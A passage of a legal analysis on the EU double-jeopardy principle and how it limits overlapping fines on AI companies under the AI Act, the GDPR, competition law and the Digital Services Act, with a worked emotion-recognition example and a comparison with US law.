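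Rulings since 2022 have mostly refined these conditions. *Engie România*, decided on 30 January 2025, concerned a gas supplier that received two administrative fines for identical facts, with no criminal court involved. According to Wahl's *ECJ*, the Romanian energy regulator fined the company 800,000 lei (about €160,000) over the transparency of its dealings with customers, and the consumer authority also fined it. Heuking's *Does the prohibition of double jeopardy ("ne bis in idem") also apply* (2025) reports that the Court allowed such a restriction of the principle under certain conditions.

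The Romanian case is closer than *bpost* to an AI company's position, because a chatbot provider that misleads its users might likewise face both a specialist regulator and a consumer authority. The Bulgarian scheme of fines and closures failed because it did not guarantee coordination. National lawmakers can therefore decide the outcome in advance by including such guarantees in the law or leaving them out.

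### Nordzucker and the reach of a national decision

*Nordzucker*, decided on the same day as *bpost*, concerned one law in two countries rather than two laws in one country. Nordzucker and Südzucker are large German sugar producers, Nordzucker with factories in the north and Südzucker in the south. Agrana is the main producer in Austria. The companies had agreed to keep out of each other's sales areas. In a telephone call in 2006, sales directors of the two German firms discussed deliveries to the Austrian market.

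The Austrian Federal Competition Authority took the case to court in September 2010, according to its *ECJ judgment on application of the non bis in idem principle published*. The German authority finished first, fining three German sugar producers in February 2014, with €195.5 million for Südzucker alone. Its decision, which became final, described the 2006 call. A Vienna court dismissed the Austrian case in 2019. On appeal, the Austrian Supreme Court asked whether it could still use the call as evidence against companies that Germany had already dealt with.

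Whether the Austrian case could proceed depended on what the German authority had punished. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), the German decision would block the Austrian case only if it rested on a finding that the cartel had an anticompetitive object or effect in Austria, and merely mentioning the Austrian market was not enough.

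If it did, the exception from *bpost* could not justify the Austrian case. Both authorities were enforcing the same EU ban on cartels and matching national rules, so they had the same aim, and a second penalty would have served no further public interest. The Austrian Supreme Court then found that the offences were not identical and that ne bis in idem did not apply, according to Binder Grösswang's *The prohibition of double jeopardy*.

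*Nordzucker* gives companies that sell the same service across Europe strong protection in theory, but less in practice. Two national authorities enforcing the same rule cannot both punish the effects in one country. But if each confines its decision to its own territory, the facts differ and neither decision blocks the other. If a French authority fined an AI company only for harm to French users, its German counterpart could still act over harm to German users. The wording of the first decision could therefore affect how many others follow, so the company has an interest in a broad one.

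### Volkswagen's two fines

The AGCM fined Volkswagen and its Italian subsidiary in August 2016 for selling diesel cars in Italy, from 2009, with software that recognised emissions tests and lowered the readings, and for advertising that stressed the cars' environmental credentials. In June 2018, while Volkswagen's appeal was under way, the public prosecutor in Braunschweig fined the German parent company €1 billion for negligent supervision of the staff who developed and installed the software. The German decision covered 10.7 million cars worldwide, about 700,000 of them sold in Italy. It became final at once, years before the Italian fine could.

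Volkswagen argued that the later German fine had made the earlier Italian one unlawful, and the Court of Justice accepted the principle in September 2023. Once a decision is final, authorities and courts may not start *or continue* another criminal case on the same facts. An older penalty that is still under appeal can therefore be overturned if the newer decision becomes final first.

If the facts were the same, the duplication could not be justified either, because the German and Italian authorities had not coordinated. Volkswagen could have foreseen proceedings in more than one country, and the two cases pursued distinct aims. But the cases ran in parallel for some months, and the German prosecutor knew of the Italian fine. The Court did not accept that coordination between a prosecutor in one country and an administrative authority in another was too difficult. The advocate general had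 suggested that the Court consider dropping the coordination requirement, but the Court kept it.

eucrim thought that Volkswagen would now probably escape the Italian fine, though it noted that the facts might not be the same after all. The Consiglio di Stato upheld the fine on 22 March 2024, relying mainly on two points.

The Italian subsidiary could not rely on the German decision because it had not been a party to that case. The advocate general had noted that the parent owned and controlled the subsidiary, which might make them the same person for this purpose, but he left the matter to the Italian court. The Italian court held that a company keeps its separate legal identity even when another company owns it. This matters for AI developers because many serve European customers through a subsidiary while a parent elsewhere trains the models. If authorities fine the two separately, each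 may be unable to rely on a final decision in the other's case.

The Italian judges also found that the facts differed. Both authorities had started from the illegal software, but the Braunschweig prosecutor then examined the test procedures and supervision in one engineering department. The German order mentioned advertising "in Europe and in the rest of the world", but the prosecutor had not examined what Italian buyers had read. The AGCM had studied the claims in Italian advertisements and catalogues and asked whether they would sway an average consumer.

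The prosecutor disagreed with this reading. The German order treated the software, the approval of the cars, their promotion and their sale as one inseparable set of facts, and the prosecutor's office confirmed in a letter that the order had covered distribution in Italy. The Consiglio di Stato did not consider itself bound by that view, because the court hearing the later challenge must make its own comparison.

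This looks like a hard standard for the company to meet. Two authorities enforcing different laws will usually have recorded some different facts, since each has its own elements to prove. Whether an advertisement misled the average consumer matters mainly because consumer law protects that consumer. By treating this as a separate material fact, the Italian court came close to restoring the legal interest criterion that the EU Court of Justice had abandoned two years earlier.

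The court added that the Italian fine would be proportionate anyway. Only €5 million of the German sum was a punishment, and the other €995 million took away what Volkswagen had saved by its breach. The Italian fine equalled about 0.0068% of the parent company's turnover in 2015. The distinction between punishing a company and recovering its gains could also matter in other cases, because a court weighing the total punishment may count little of a huge sum that the company has already paid.

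Galantini mainly objects to how the ruling describes the AGCM's powers. The court had called the Italian procedure only "possibly punitive", since the authority can also investigate a practice and ban it without imposing a fine. She argues that a court should be able to cancel a duplicate fine and leave the ban in place, and that a company that later broke the ban would commit a new breach, for which it could be penalised. On that view, protecting consumers does not require the second fine. Her solution would suit AI cases well, because a regulator's most urgent task after an accident is usually to get the developer to change something.

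In both *Nordzucker* and *Volkswagen*, the national courts rejected the double jeopardy defence because the two proceedings concerned different facts. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a company's chances depend heavily on how closely a national judge reads the earlier decision, and that courts may never reach the conditions for justifying a duplication.

### Penalties from outside the EU

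Because Article 50 protects only those "finally acquitted or convicted within the Union", an American, British or Canadian penalty blocks nothing there.

The Court of Justice had reached this result in June 2006, before the Charter became binding, in *Showa Denko* and *SGL Carbon*. The companies belonged to a worldwide graphite electrode cartel and had already paid fines in the United States when the Commission fined them. They argued that the Commission should at least have deducted the American fines. The Court replied that foreign authorities had acted under their own laws to protect their own markets, that no principle of international law prevented several states from punishing the same conduct, and that the Commission did not have to deduct the fines paid abroad.

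Part of this reasoning relies on the authorities protecting different interests, a factor that since 2022 no longer decides whether two offences are the same. But the words "within the Union" lead to the same result. The Schengen Convention, which also binds Norway and Switzerland, has its own ban on second prosecutions, meant to let people move freely between the participating countries without fear of another trial.

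An authority can still choose to credit a foreign penalty. The Braunschweig prosecutor took Volkswagen's very large American penalty into account, in the company's favour, when calculating how much gain to recover. Even a final judgment for California against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would therefore leave the AI Office free to impose a full fine for the same facts. OpenAI could ask the Office for a lower fine but could not insist on one under Article 50.

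### Does the exception swallow the rule?

A right not to be tried twice should apply at the start of the second case, when it can still spare the defendant a second trial. But several of the conditions in *bpost* can be checked only after both authorities have finished, including whether they coordinated well and whether the total penalty was proportionate. Bobek made this point, and the judges conceded in *bpost* that a full assessment is possible only afterwards. A company may therefore have to go through the whole second case to learn that it should never have happened, and by then the protection works more like a limit on the total fine.

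Critics also worry that the exception is too easy to satisfy. Two authorities usually enforce different laws, and different laws can nearly always be said to have different aims. Van Cleynenbreugel, in *BPost and Nordzucker*, notes that although the principle seems simple, its exceptions and its personal and territorial scope keep causing problems of interpretation.

One argument against a strict rule is that it would reward the wrong companies. Each authority protects something different, and often only one has the expertise or power to deal with the more serious side of the conduct. If any final decision barred further cases, bpost's acquittal on a charge of discrimination would have shielded it from a charge of driving out rivals, a question the postal regulator had expressly left aside. The competition fine was also sixteen times larger than the postal regulator's. Under a strict rule,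 a company could try to avoid a large regulator by having a small one decide its case quickly. The Court instead lets the more serious case go ahead and controls the total penalty.

The exception has limits. The Bulgarian authorities failed the coordination requirement, the German and Italian authorities would have failed it if the facts had been the same, and *Nordzucker* rules out two penalties with the same aim. Coordination seems the most reliable of these safeguards because a court can check it against letters, meetings and dates. The requirement of complementary aims is weaker because lawmakers write the aims of their own laws and can describe a new law as complementary to an old one even where the two forbid much the same thing.

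### The Digital Markets Act and Article 102

The dispute over the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 is about this point. The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platform companies such as Apple, Google and Meta. Many of these duties grew out of earlier cases under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The DMA leaves competition law in force, so one business practice can break both the DMA and Article 102.

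The official position is that Article 102 protects undistorted competition, while the DMA is meant to keep digital markets open to challengers and fair to the businesses that depend on them. Under Article 102, the authority must show that a company is dominant and abused its position in a particular market, whereas a designated gatekeeper must comply with the DMA's list of obligations whether or not anyone proves harm to competition.

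cep's *Abuse of Dominance and the DMA*, a critique from 2021 of the Commission's draft, predicted that the Court of Justice would probably allow a second trial on the basis of its earlier case law. The think tank wanted the Court to abandon that case law. Failing that, it asked the European Parliament to write into the DMA that a later fine must take an earlier one into account. The Court did change its definition of the same offence a year later, but it kept two trials possible, and crediting became one of the conditions.

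Colangelo (2022), in *The Digital Markets Act and EU Antitrust Enforcement*, saw a risk of "triple jeopardy", because national competition law can apply on top of the DMA and EU competition law. He recommended fully centralising DMA enforcement at EU level and narrowing the law's scope. Andreangeli (2022), in *The Digital Markets Act, EU Competition Enforcement and Fundamental Rights*, asked more generally whether applying the DMA and competition law concurrently was compatible with Article 50.

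Later work has concentrated on managing the overlap. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, treats the DMA and competition law as layers of regulation and relies on ne bis in idem and cooperation between authorities to govern how they interact. Peters and Kozak (2025), in *Double Jeopardy of Article 102 TFEU and the DMA*, examine several scenarios of duplicate enforcement, some more likely than others. They look for solutions in the European Competition Network, through which the Commission and national competition authorities share out cases.

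Peters and Kozak use Booking.com as a cautionary example. Several national authorities separately investigated the website's clauses barring hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. In 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted a compromise that kept some of these clauses, while Germany's banned them altogether. Although the authorities belonged to the same network and enforced the same EU rules, the company ended up with different obligations for the same contracts. Peters and Kozak consider both stronger coordination within the network and a new division of powers between the Commission and national authorities.

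The most far-reaching criticism comes from Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), who argue in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality* that in practice the Commission runs the DMA as a standing system for controlling the conduct of single companies, functionally equivalent to Article 102. They challenge the DMA's legal basis, but their argument would also matter for ne bis in idem. If a court agreed that the two laws do the same job, a second fine for identical facts would resemble the second cartel fine in *Nordzucker*, and the exception could not justify it. If the court instead accepted the aims that lawmakers gave the DMA, it would follow *bpost*.

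Apple has been fined under both Article 102 and the DMA for similar restrictions. In March 2024 the Commission fined it €1.8 billion under Article 102 for stopping music streaming services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions outside its App Store. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the DMA for restricting how app developers more generally direct customers to offers elsewhere. But the fines cover different periods and different groups of developers, so a court could find the facts similar rather than the same and avoid deciding whether both laws can punish the same conduct. Apple also challenged both fines, and neither can block the other until one is final.

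## Can penalties under the EU AI Act be added to data protection and other fines?

Penalties under the AI Act can often be added to other fines. The Act leaves data protection, consumer and competition law in force, so a company can owe one fine under the Act and another under a different law for the same conduct. Both the EU Charter and the Act limit these combined fines. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

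The Omnibus mostly addressed duplication within the AI Act, where several national authorities might previously have pursued the same large developer under the same rules. It did much less about duplication between the Act and other laws, where companies still depend on authorities to consult each other and keep track of the total fines.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, the finished products that run on them. A system's provider develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer uses it at work. The Commission, through the AI Office, already had sole charge of the models. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office now also has exclusive competence over some systems.

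| Who is under suspicion | Enforcer under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | AI Office |
| Provider of a system built on its own group's model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT | AI Office |
| Provider of AI inside a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok in X | AI Office |
| Provider of a system built on another company's model | National authority |
| Deployer using another company's system | National authority |
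| Provider in one of the listed exceptions | National authority |

The exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and systems provided by police forces, border agencies or financial institutions. They apply only to systems built on a model from the provider's own corporate group. The AI Office keeps responsibility for any system that is part of a very large platform.

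The exception for police forces, border agencies and financial institutions is poorly worded. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that article, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, concerns only financial institutions. Read literally, the exception would never cover the police. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, applies the condition only to financial institutions, which is the more sensible reading.

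After *Nordzucker*, national authorities enforcing the same rule can each punish the harm in their own territory, so ne bis in idem might have allowed up to 27 fines against a chatbot developer under the AI Act. Exclusive competence prevents this by leaving the developer with a single enforcer.

A single incident can still involve two regulators. If a bank's customer service chatbot runs on ChatGPT and breaks the Act, the AI Office deals with OpenAI and a national authority deals with the bank. Ne bis in idem, the rule against double punishment, does not protect either company, because each is responsible for its own part.

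If a national authority suspects that a company supervised by the AI Office has broken the Act, it can ask the Office to investigate. The request must give reasons, and the Office must reply within four months, either agreeing to act or explaining why it will not. The deadline applies only to the reply. If the Office declines, the Act gives the national authority no power to take over the case, though a regulator enforcing another law could still act.

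Article 88 lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over the developer of an underlying model when they need this for their own work. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

### The missing national authorities

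Member states had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those eight choices still awaited final adoption. Denmark had not named its supervisor by 6 August 2026, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T.

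Every member state does have a data protection authority, however. Where nobody yet enforces the AI Act, a GDPR case can become final before the AI authority opens its first case. This affects the order of the fines and the chance to coordinate them.

The eight countries had chosen very different bodies. Italy listed its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer rights centre, Spain a specialist AI agency and Ireland a government minister. Luxembourg proposed its data protection commission. These bodies are contact points, and a country with one contact point can have several market surveillance authorities. But the choice can determine whether one body or two handles a breach of both the AI Act and another law.

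The national authorities meet in the European AI Board, which has one representative for each member state. The Board could help them agree on who should take a case, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Board's tasks are limited to advice and coordination, so it cannot assign cases.

### Ceilings, and what happens to earlier fines

The AI Act has three levels of fine, set out as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. Each is capped at a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The table shows these caps, and those of three other EU laws, for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

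| Breach | Ceiling | At €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | 7% or €35 million | €140 million |
| AI Act: most other duties | 3% or €15 million | €60 million |
| AI Act: misleading an authority | 1% or €7.5 million | €20 million |
| GDPR: most serious breaches | 4% or €20 million | €80 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €120 million |
| EU competition law | 10% | €200 million |

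No EU law caps the total fines for breaches of several of these laws. But when an authority decides whether to fine a company under the AI Act, and how much, Article 99(7) requires it to consider, among other factors and "as appropriate", whether other authorities have already fined the company under other EU or national law for the same activity or omission.

This clause is broader than ne bis in idem in two ways. It does not require the earlier fine to be final, so an authority should consider one that is still under appeal. It also refers to the same "activity or omission", which seems a looser test than identical facts linked in time and place. Volkswagen lost its double jeopardy defence in Italy because the court found different facts, but a company in a similar position could still ask for a lower fine under Article 99(7).

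The clause is much weaker in practice. An authority must consider the earlier fine but need not deduct it, and the Act gives no formula. The clause also refers only to administrative fines under EU or national law, so it does not cover penalties under American or British law or fines from a criminal court.

Under a neighbouring clause, authorities are to consider fines that other market surveillance authorities have imposed on the same company for the same infringement. *Nordzucker* rules out two such penalties for identical facts, so the clause probably matters most where authorities in different countries have each fined the company for the harm in their own territory.

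The duty in Article 99(7) to consider earlier fines does not apply in every AI Act case. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that the new Article 75c extends Article 99(7) to the AI Office when it fines a company over an AI system. Fines on developers of general-purpose models follow Article 101 instead. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made, but does not list earlier fines.

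Suppose a data protection authority has fined a developer for using personal data unlawfully, and the AI Office then brings a case on the same facts. If the case concerns the developer's chatbot, the Office has an express duty to consider the earlier fine. If it concerns the model behind the chatbot, the Office has only a general duty to act proportionately. That duty, together with the Charter, would probably lead to a similar result, but the company would have less explicit legal text to rely on.

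### Which of the rules are binding

Much of what the Omnibus offers companies worried about double punishment is in its recitals. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble of an EU law, which contains the recitals, has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. Courts do use recitals, however, to interpret unclear provisions.

| Rule | Where | Force |
|---|---|---|
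| The AI Office answers national requests within four months | Article 75 | Binding, but the Office may decline to act |
| An authority considers earlier fines for the same activity | Article 99(7) | Binding, with no set reduction |
| AI authorities and fundamental rights bodies cooperate | Article 77 | Binding |
| The AI Office uses information it collects on AI systems only for the AI Act | Article 75a(8) | Binding |
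| Authorities avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement | Recital 4 | Not binding |
| Member states respect ne bis in idem when banned conduct is also a crime | Recital 15 | A reminder of a binding Charter right |
| Authorities count earlier final fines so that the total is proportionate | Recital 32 | Not binding |
| Evidence passes between AI Act and Digital Services Act cases only if the company agrees | Recital 32 | Not binding |

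Recital 4 is the closest the Omnibus comes to a general policy against duplication. It states that enforcing sectoral and national laws should not create overlaps and that this is important, but no article turns this into a duty that a company could enforce in court.

Recital 32, on exchanging views and taking earlier final fines into account, is mainly addressed to the authorities that enforce the AI Act and those that enforce the Digital Services Act, such as the Commission departments dealing with X. It contains no such instruction for data protection authorities.

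The AI Act's binding articles prevent some duplication by removing requirements. The European Union amended Article 2 so that, for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, the Commission can limit parts of the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. A company cannot then be fined a second time under parts that no longer apply to it. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. GDPR requirements remain in place, because under Article 2(7) the Act does not affect the GDPR.

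### Sharing views but not evidence

The conditions for a justified second fine include real coordination between the authorities, and authorities usually coordinate by exchanging information. The Omnibus makes this harder because, under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects with its powers over AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation".

The article has no exception for consent, but recital 32 allows evidence to pass to a Digital Services Act case if the company agrees. A court could reconcile the two by treating the company's agreement as a waiver of a protection that exists for its benefit. On a strict reading, however, the article prevails and consent makes no difference.

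Article 77, however, lets authorities that protect fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documents it holds under the Act that they need for their work. The market surveillance authority must provide access without undue delay. Data protection authorities should qualify, since the Charter protects personal data as a fundamental right. Because Article 77 is itself part of the AI Act, sharing a file under it arguably serves "the purpose of this Regulation". It is less clear whether a data protection authority could then use the file to fine the company under the GDPR.

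In practice the barrier may delay authorities more than it deprives them of evidence. EU lawmakers confirmed in recital 36 that rights bodies keep any power they have to request information directly from companies. In competition law, the Court of Justice held in *Dow Benelux* (1989) that the Commission could not use documents from one investigation as evidence in another, but could open a new inquiry because of what it had seen in them. If the same rule applies here, the AI Office could alert its colleagues, who would then ask the company for the documents again.

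A company that refuses to let authorities share evidence will probably have to answer the same questions twice, but agreeing helps both authorities build their cases. A company that refused would also have trouble arguing in court that the authorities had failed to coordinate, particularly if they had exchanged views as they should under recital 32.

### Time limits and settled cases

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs proceedings against model developers and has applied since 10 August 2026. It gives the Commission five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. The period also pauses while a decision is before the Court of Justice.

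These time limits are long. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026. For conduct that ended in July 2026, a request in October 2026 would move the deadline from July 2031 to October 2031, and further steps could move it as far as July 2036. Other authorities will often finish first, and the longer the AI Office then waits, the harder it becomes to show that the two cases were close in time.

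Similar rules for AI systems were still a draft in October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the text that the Commission published on 12 October, with comments open until 9 November and adoption planned for the end of the year. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limitation period for fines, again with a ten-year cap, and companies would see much of the evidence only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, broadly supported the rules in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) but asked for more protection for third parties that supply information.

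The Commission describes the draft as covering access to the file, procedural safeguards and limitation periods. That list does not mention consulting other regulators or crediting their fines, so the AI Office will have to develop its approach as cases arise.

Under Article 75b, a company can offer commitments to comply, and the AI Office can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company avoids a fine, but this may not protect it from other regulators. Ne bis in idem requires a final decision on the merits, and the Office can accept commitments without deciding whether the company broke the law. Similarly, the Court of Justice held in *Gasorba* (2017) that a Commission decision accepting commitments in a competition case did not stop national courts from examining the same agreements.

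A decision to close the case because the Office found no breach looks more like an acquittal. But the Commission may reopen a closed case against a model developer if the information was wrong or the model's risks change significantly. A data protection authority could therefore argue that the decision is not final.

### What *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* requires

An authority enforcing one law sometimes has to decide whether a company has broken another law. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining its users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites unless the users freely agreed. It found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by imposing terms that broke the GDPR. Facebook replied that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR, and that its lead authority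 was in Ireland.

The Court of Justice ruled on the dispute (case C-252/21) in July 2023. A competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse, but it does not become a data protection authority by doing so and cannot enforce the GDPR in its own right. It must also follow certain steps:

1. It must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
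2. If the scope of the ruling is unclear, or a data protection authority is investigating, it must consult that authority and may have to wait.
3. If no data protection authority has acted but it suspects a GDPR breach, it must still consult them.
4. If they raise no objection, or do not reply within a reasonable time, it can go ahead.

The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have done this. Before its decision, it contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish authorities. They said they were not investigating similar facts, and none objected.

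The ruling concerned competition law, but the Court relied on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, which binds every national authority and the EU's own institutions. A market surveillance authority that needs to decide whether an employer used personal data lawfully would probably have to consult the data protection authority in the same way. An earlier decision by the data protection authority on that point could bind it.

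The Court did not decide whether both authorities could fine the company, because the Bundeskartellamt had not imposed a fine. The consultation is still relevant to that question because it leaves a record of coordination.

### A worked example: emotion recognition at work

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion runs call centres in one EU country. Throughout 2027 it uses software, bought from another firm, that infers employees' emotions from their voices. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The GDPR probably forbids this use too, because the voice data are personal and employees can seldom refuse their employer freely enough for their consent to be valid.

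The company is a deployer using another firm's system, so the national market surveillance authority enforces the AI Act against it and can fine it up to €140 million. The data protection authority, which can fine it up to €80 million, acts first and imposes a €40 million fine in early 2028. The company pays and does not appeal, so the decision becomes final. The market surveillance authority then opens its case.

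The authority has to establish whether ne bis in idem applies before it considers the conditions for a justified second fine. Both fines are large and punitive enough to count as criminal, the first is final, and both cases are against the same company, so the answer depends on whether the facts are the same. If the data protection decision punished the company for analysing its staff's voices with this software during 2027, the facts look identical, because using the software and processing the voices were one act.

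If the data protection authority punished the company only for failing to inform staff, or for keeping recordings too long, the facts differ and the company has no defence under Article 50 of the Charter. The market surveillance authority must still consider the €40 million fine under Article 99(7). A finding that the facts are only similar would also be consistent with *Nordzucker* and *Volkswagen*. If the facts are the same, the market surveillance authority must satisfy every condition in *bpost*.

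The requirement of a basis in law is probably the easiest to meet. The AI Act and the GDPR each provide for fines, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act keeps the GDPR in force alongside it. The member state must also have adopted its own penalty rules under Article 99, and a country that is late in naming its authorities may not have done so.

**Complementary aims.** The outcome is most uncertain on this point. The AI Act's original recitals justify the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable, can lead to discrimination and intrudes on people's rights, and that employers have power over their staff. The GDPR also protects against intrusion, and the imbalance of power is a main reason why employees' consent is suspect under it. The company could therefore argue that both fines protect workers from the same intrusion, which would make them similar to the two cartel fines in *Nordzucker*.

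The AI Act authority has a better case if its decision focuses on what the data protection authority left out, such as whether the software misjudged some accents or whether supervisors used its scores in decisions on pay. A decision that only repeats that the company monitored its staff's emotions without permission would be easier to challenge.

**Foreseeability.** The company could hardly claim surprise, because lawmakers published the ban in 2024 and Article 99(7) explicitly covers cases where one activity may lead to fines under several laws. The duty to cooperate in Article 77 probably makes coordination between the authorities predictable enough too.

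The market surveillance authority should contact the data protection authority before opening its case, ask for the findings and the evidence it may lawfully receive, and agree on which questions remain. It should keep a record of these steps so that a court can check them.

If the country named its market surveillance authority only in 2028, the two authorities could not have worked in parallel during the first case. A court might accept that coordination began as soon as possible, or it might decide that the state should not benefit from its own delay. No judgment under the AI Act settles this yet.

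**Closeness in time.** If the second fine came in mid-2029, the gap would be about as long as the one the Court of Justice accepted in *bpost*. A longer gap would not be automatically unlawful, but the authority would need to explain it, for instance by pointing to the complexity of testing the software.

**Overall proportionality.** The authority must take the €40 million into account. Suppose it would have fined the company €70 million if it had been the only authority involved. It could then proceed in several ways:

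| Approach | New fine | Total | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the earlier fine | €70 million | €110 million | Probably annulled or reduced |
| Reduce the new fine in part | €50 million | €90 million | Defensible if the decision explains why |
| Deduct the earlier fine in full | €30 million | €70 million | Safest |

The law does not require the full deduction. An authority might reasonably say that the €40 million fine punished the misuse of data and only part of what the AI Act forbids. It is also unclear how high the total may go. The company would argue that the total should not exceed the higher of the two ceilings, which would limit the new fine to €100 million. The GDPR limits the total in this way for linked breaches of the GDPR itself, but no such rule covers linked breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. On a literal reading, the new fine alone could reach €140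 million.

If the authority thinks €40 million is enough punishment, it can order the company to stop using the software instead of fining it, because an order that only ends a breach is not punitive.

Crediting an earlier fine can also go wrong. If the company had appealed the €40 million fine, the market surveillance authority would have had to consider it before knowing whether it would stand. If a court had later annulled it, as happened to the postal fine in *bpost*, the company would have kept a reduction for a fine it never had to pay.

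The opposite problem arises if the company uses the software in several countries. Under the one-stop shop, one data protection authority may decide for all of them, while each country's market surveillance authority can penalise the use on its own territory. If three market surveillance authorities each deducted the full €40 million, the company would receive €120 million in reductions after paying €40 million once. The AI Act has no rule for dividing the deduction, so the authorities would have to agree on one.

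If the market surveillance authority had acted first, the data protection authority would have had to meet the same Charter conditions under a vaguer statute. The GDPR lets authorities weigh any mitigating factor, but it has no clause on fines imposed under other laws. The company might therefore prefer the AI Act case to come last.

### One authority, one decision

The analysis changes if a single body enforces both laws, as Luxembourg's data protection commission might. It could investigate the call centres once and issue one decision covering both breaches. In a comparable 2019 case, *Powszechny Zakład Ubezpieczeń na Życie*, Poland's competition authority had fined an insurer under both Polish and EU competition law. The Court of Justice held that ne bis in idem does not apply when an authority fines a company under two laws in the same decision, because the principle protects against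 a second proceeding.

The commission would therefore not have to show that the two laws have complementary aims, or that it had coordinated with anyone. In principle the two ceilings add up to €220 million, or 11% of the company's turnover, but Article 49 of the Charter would still require that the penalties not be disproportionate to the offence. One official would at least see the total before deciding on either fine.

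The advantage depends on the commission handling both breaches in a single case. If it issued its GDPR decision first and opened an AI Act case after that decision became final, the company could invoke ne bis in idem against the same authority, and a court might well ask why the commission had not dealt with both breaches at once.

The Commission is in a similar position with very large platforms, because it enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against them. But it runs a procedure under each law, and the rules on using evidence keep those procedures separate. It could fine a platform that ignored the ban on fake intimate images up to 7% of turnover under the AI Act and up to 6% under the Digital Services Act. Under recital 32, its assessment should start with the platform's risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and the AI Office can act later if the AI Act has been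 broken. The Commission alone would then have to meet the conditions that *bpost* set for two separate authorities.

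## What limits repeated penalties in the United States?

American law does little to stop several authorities from penalising an AI company for the same conduct. The Fifth Amendment's Double Jeopardy Clause applies only when the same government brings two criminal cases over "the same offence". The public cases over AI safety so far are civil, and most of the enforcers belong to different governments. Companies therefore depend on weaker protections, such as prosecutors' own policies, negotiated settlements, the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and federal laws that override state ones.

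### Why civil penalties rarely count

In the 1980s John Hudson was chairman and controlling shareholder of two Oklahoma banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, concluded that Hudson and two fellow officers had arranged loans to other people that were really for Hudson. He needed the money to recover bank stock he had pledged as collateral. According to the OCC, the loans cost the banks almost $900,000 and contributed to their failure.

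The OCC assessed penalties of $100,000 against Hudson and $50,000 against each of the others. In October 1989 the three settled for $16,500, $15,000 and $12,500, and agreed to stay out of banking without regulators' written permission. In August 1992 federal prosecutors indicted them on 22 counts over the same loans. The settlements did not protect them, because the agreements left other federal authorities free to bring their own actions.

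In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed a criminal prosecution to follow fines and a ban from banking because those earlier penalties were civil. Courts must begin with what the legislature intended. If it meant a penalty to be civil, a court may treat it as criminal only on the "clearest proof" that it is criminal in form and effect. Congress had called the fines civil, and it had given administrative agencies the power to impose the ban, which the justices took as a sign that the ban was civil too. The penalties did not become criminal because the same conduct was also a crime or because they would deter others.

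In *Hudson*, the Court largely abandoned a 1989 test that was more generous to defendants. Irwin Halper had gone to prison for submitting 65 false Medicare claims, each inflated by $9. The government then sought a civil penalty of about $130,000 for a fraud worth less than $600. The Court held that a civil penalty so far out of proportion to the government's loss could count as a second punishment. In *Hudson* it called that test unworkable because every civil penalty deters to some extent.

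Justice Stevens agreed with the result in *Hudson* but thought the Court could have reached it under the older *Blockburger* test, which treats two offences as different if each requires proof of something the other does not. The OCC had to show that the loans broke lending rules, and the prosecutors had to show facts such as false entries in the banks' books. An AI company's double jeopardy claim would often fail on this ground as well, because deceiving consumers and breaking into a computer have different elements.

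### Dual sovereignty

Even a company that passed the *Hudson* test would have no double jeopardy protection against a second government. In 2015 a police officer in Mobile, Alabama, stopped Terance Gamble over a damaged headlight and found a loaded handgun in his car. Because Gamble had a robbery conviction, possessing the gun violated both Alabama and federal law. He pleaded guilty in the state case, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun.

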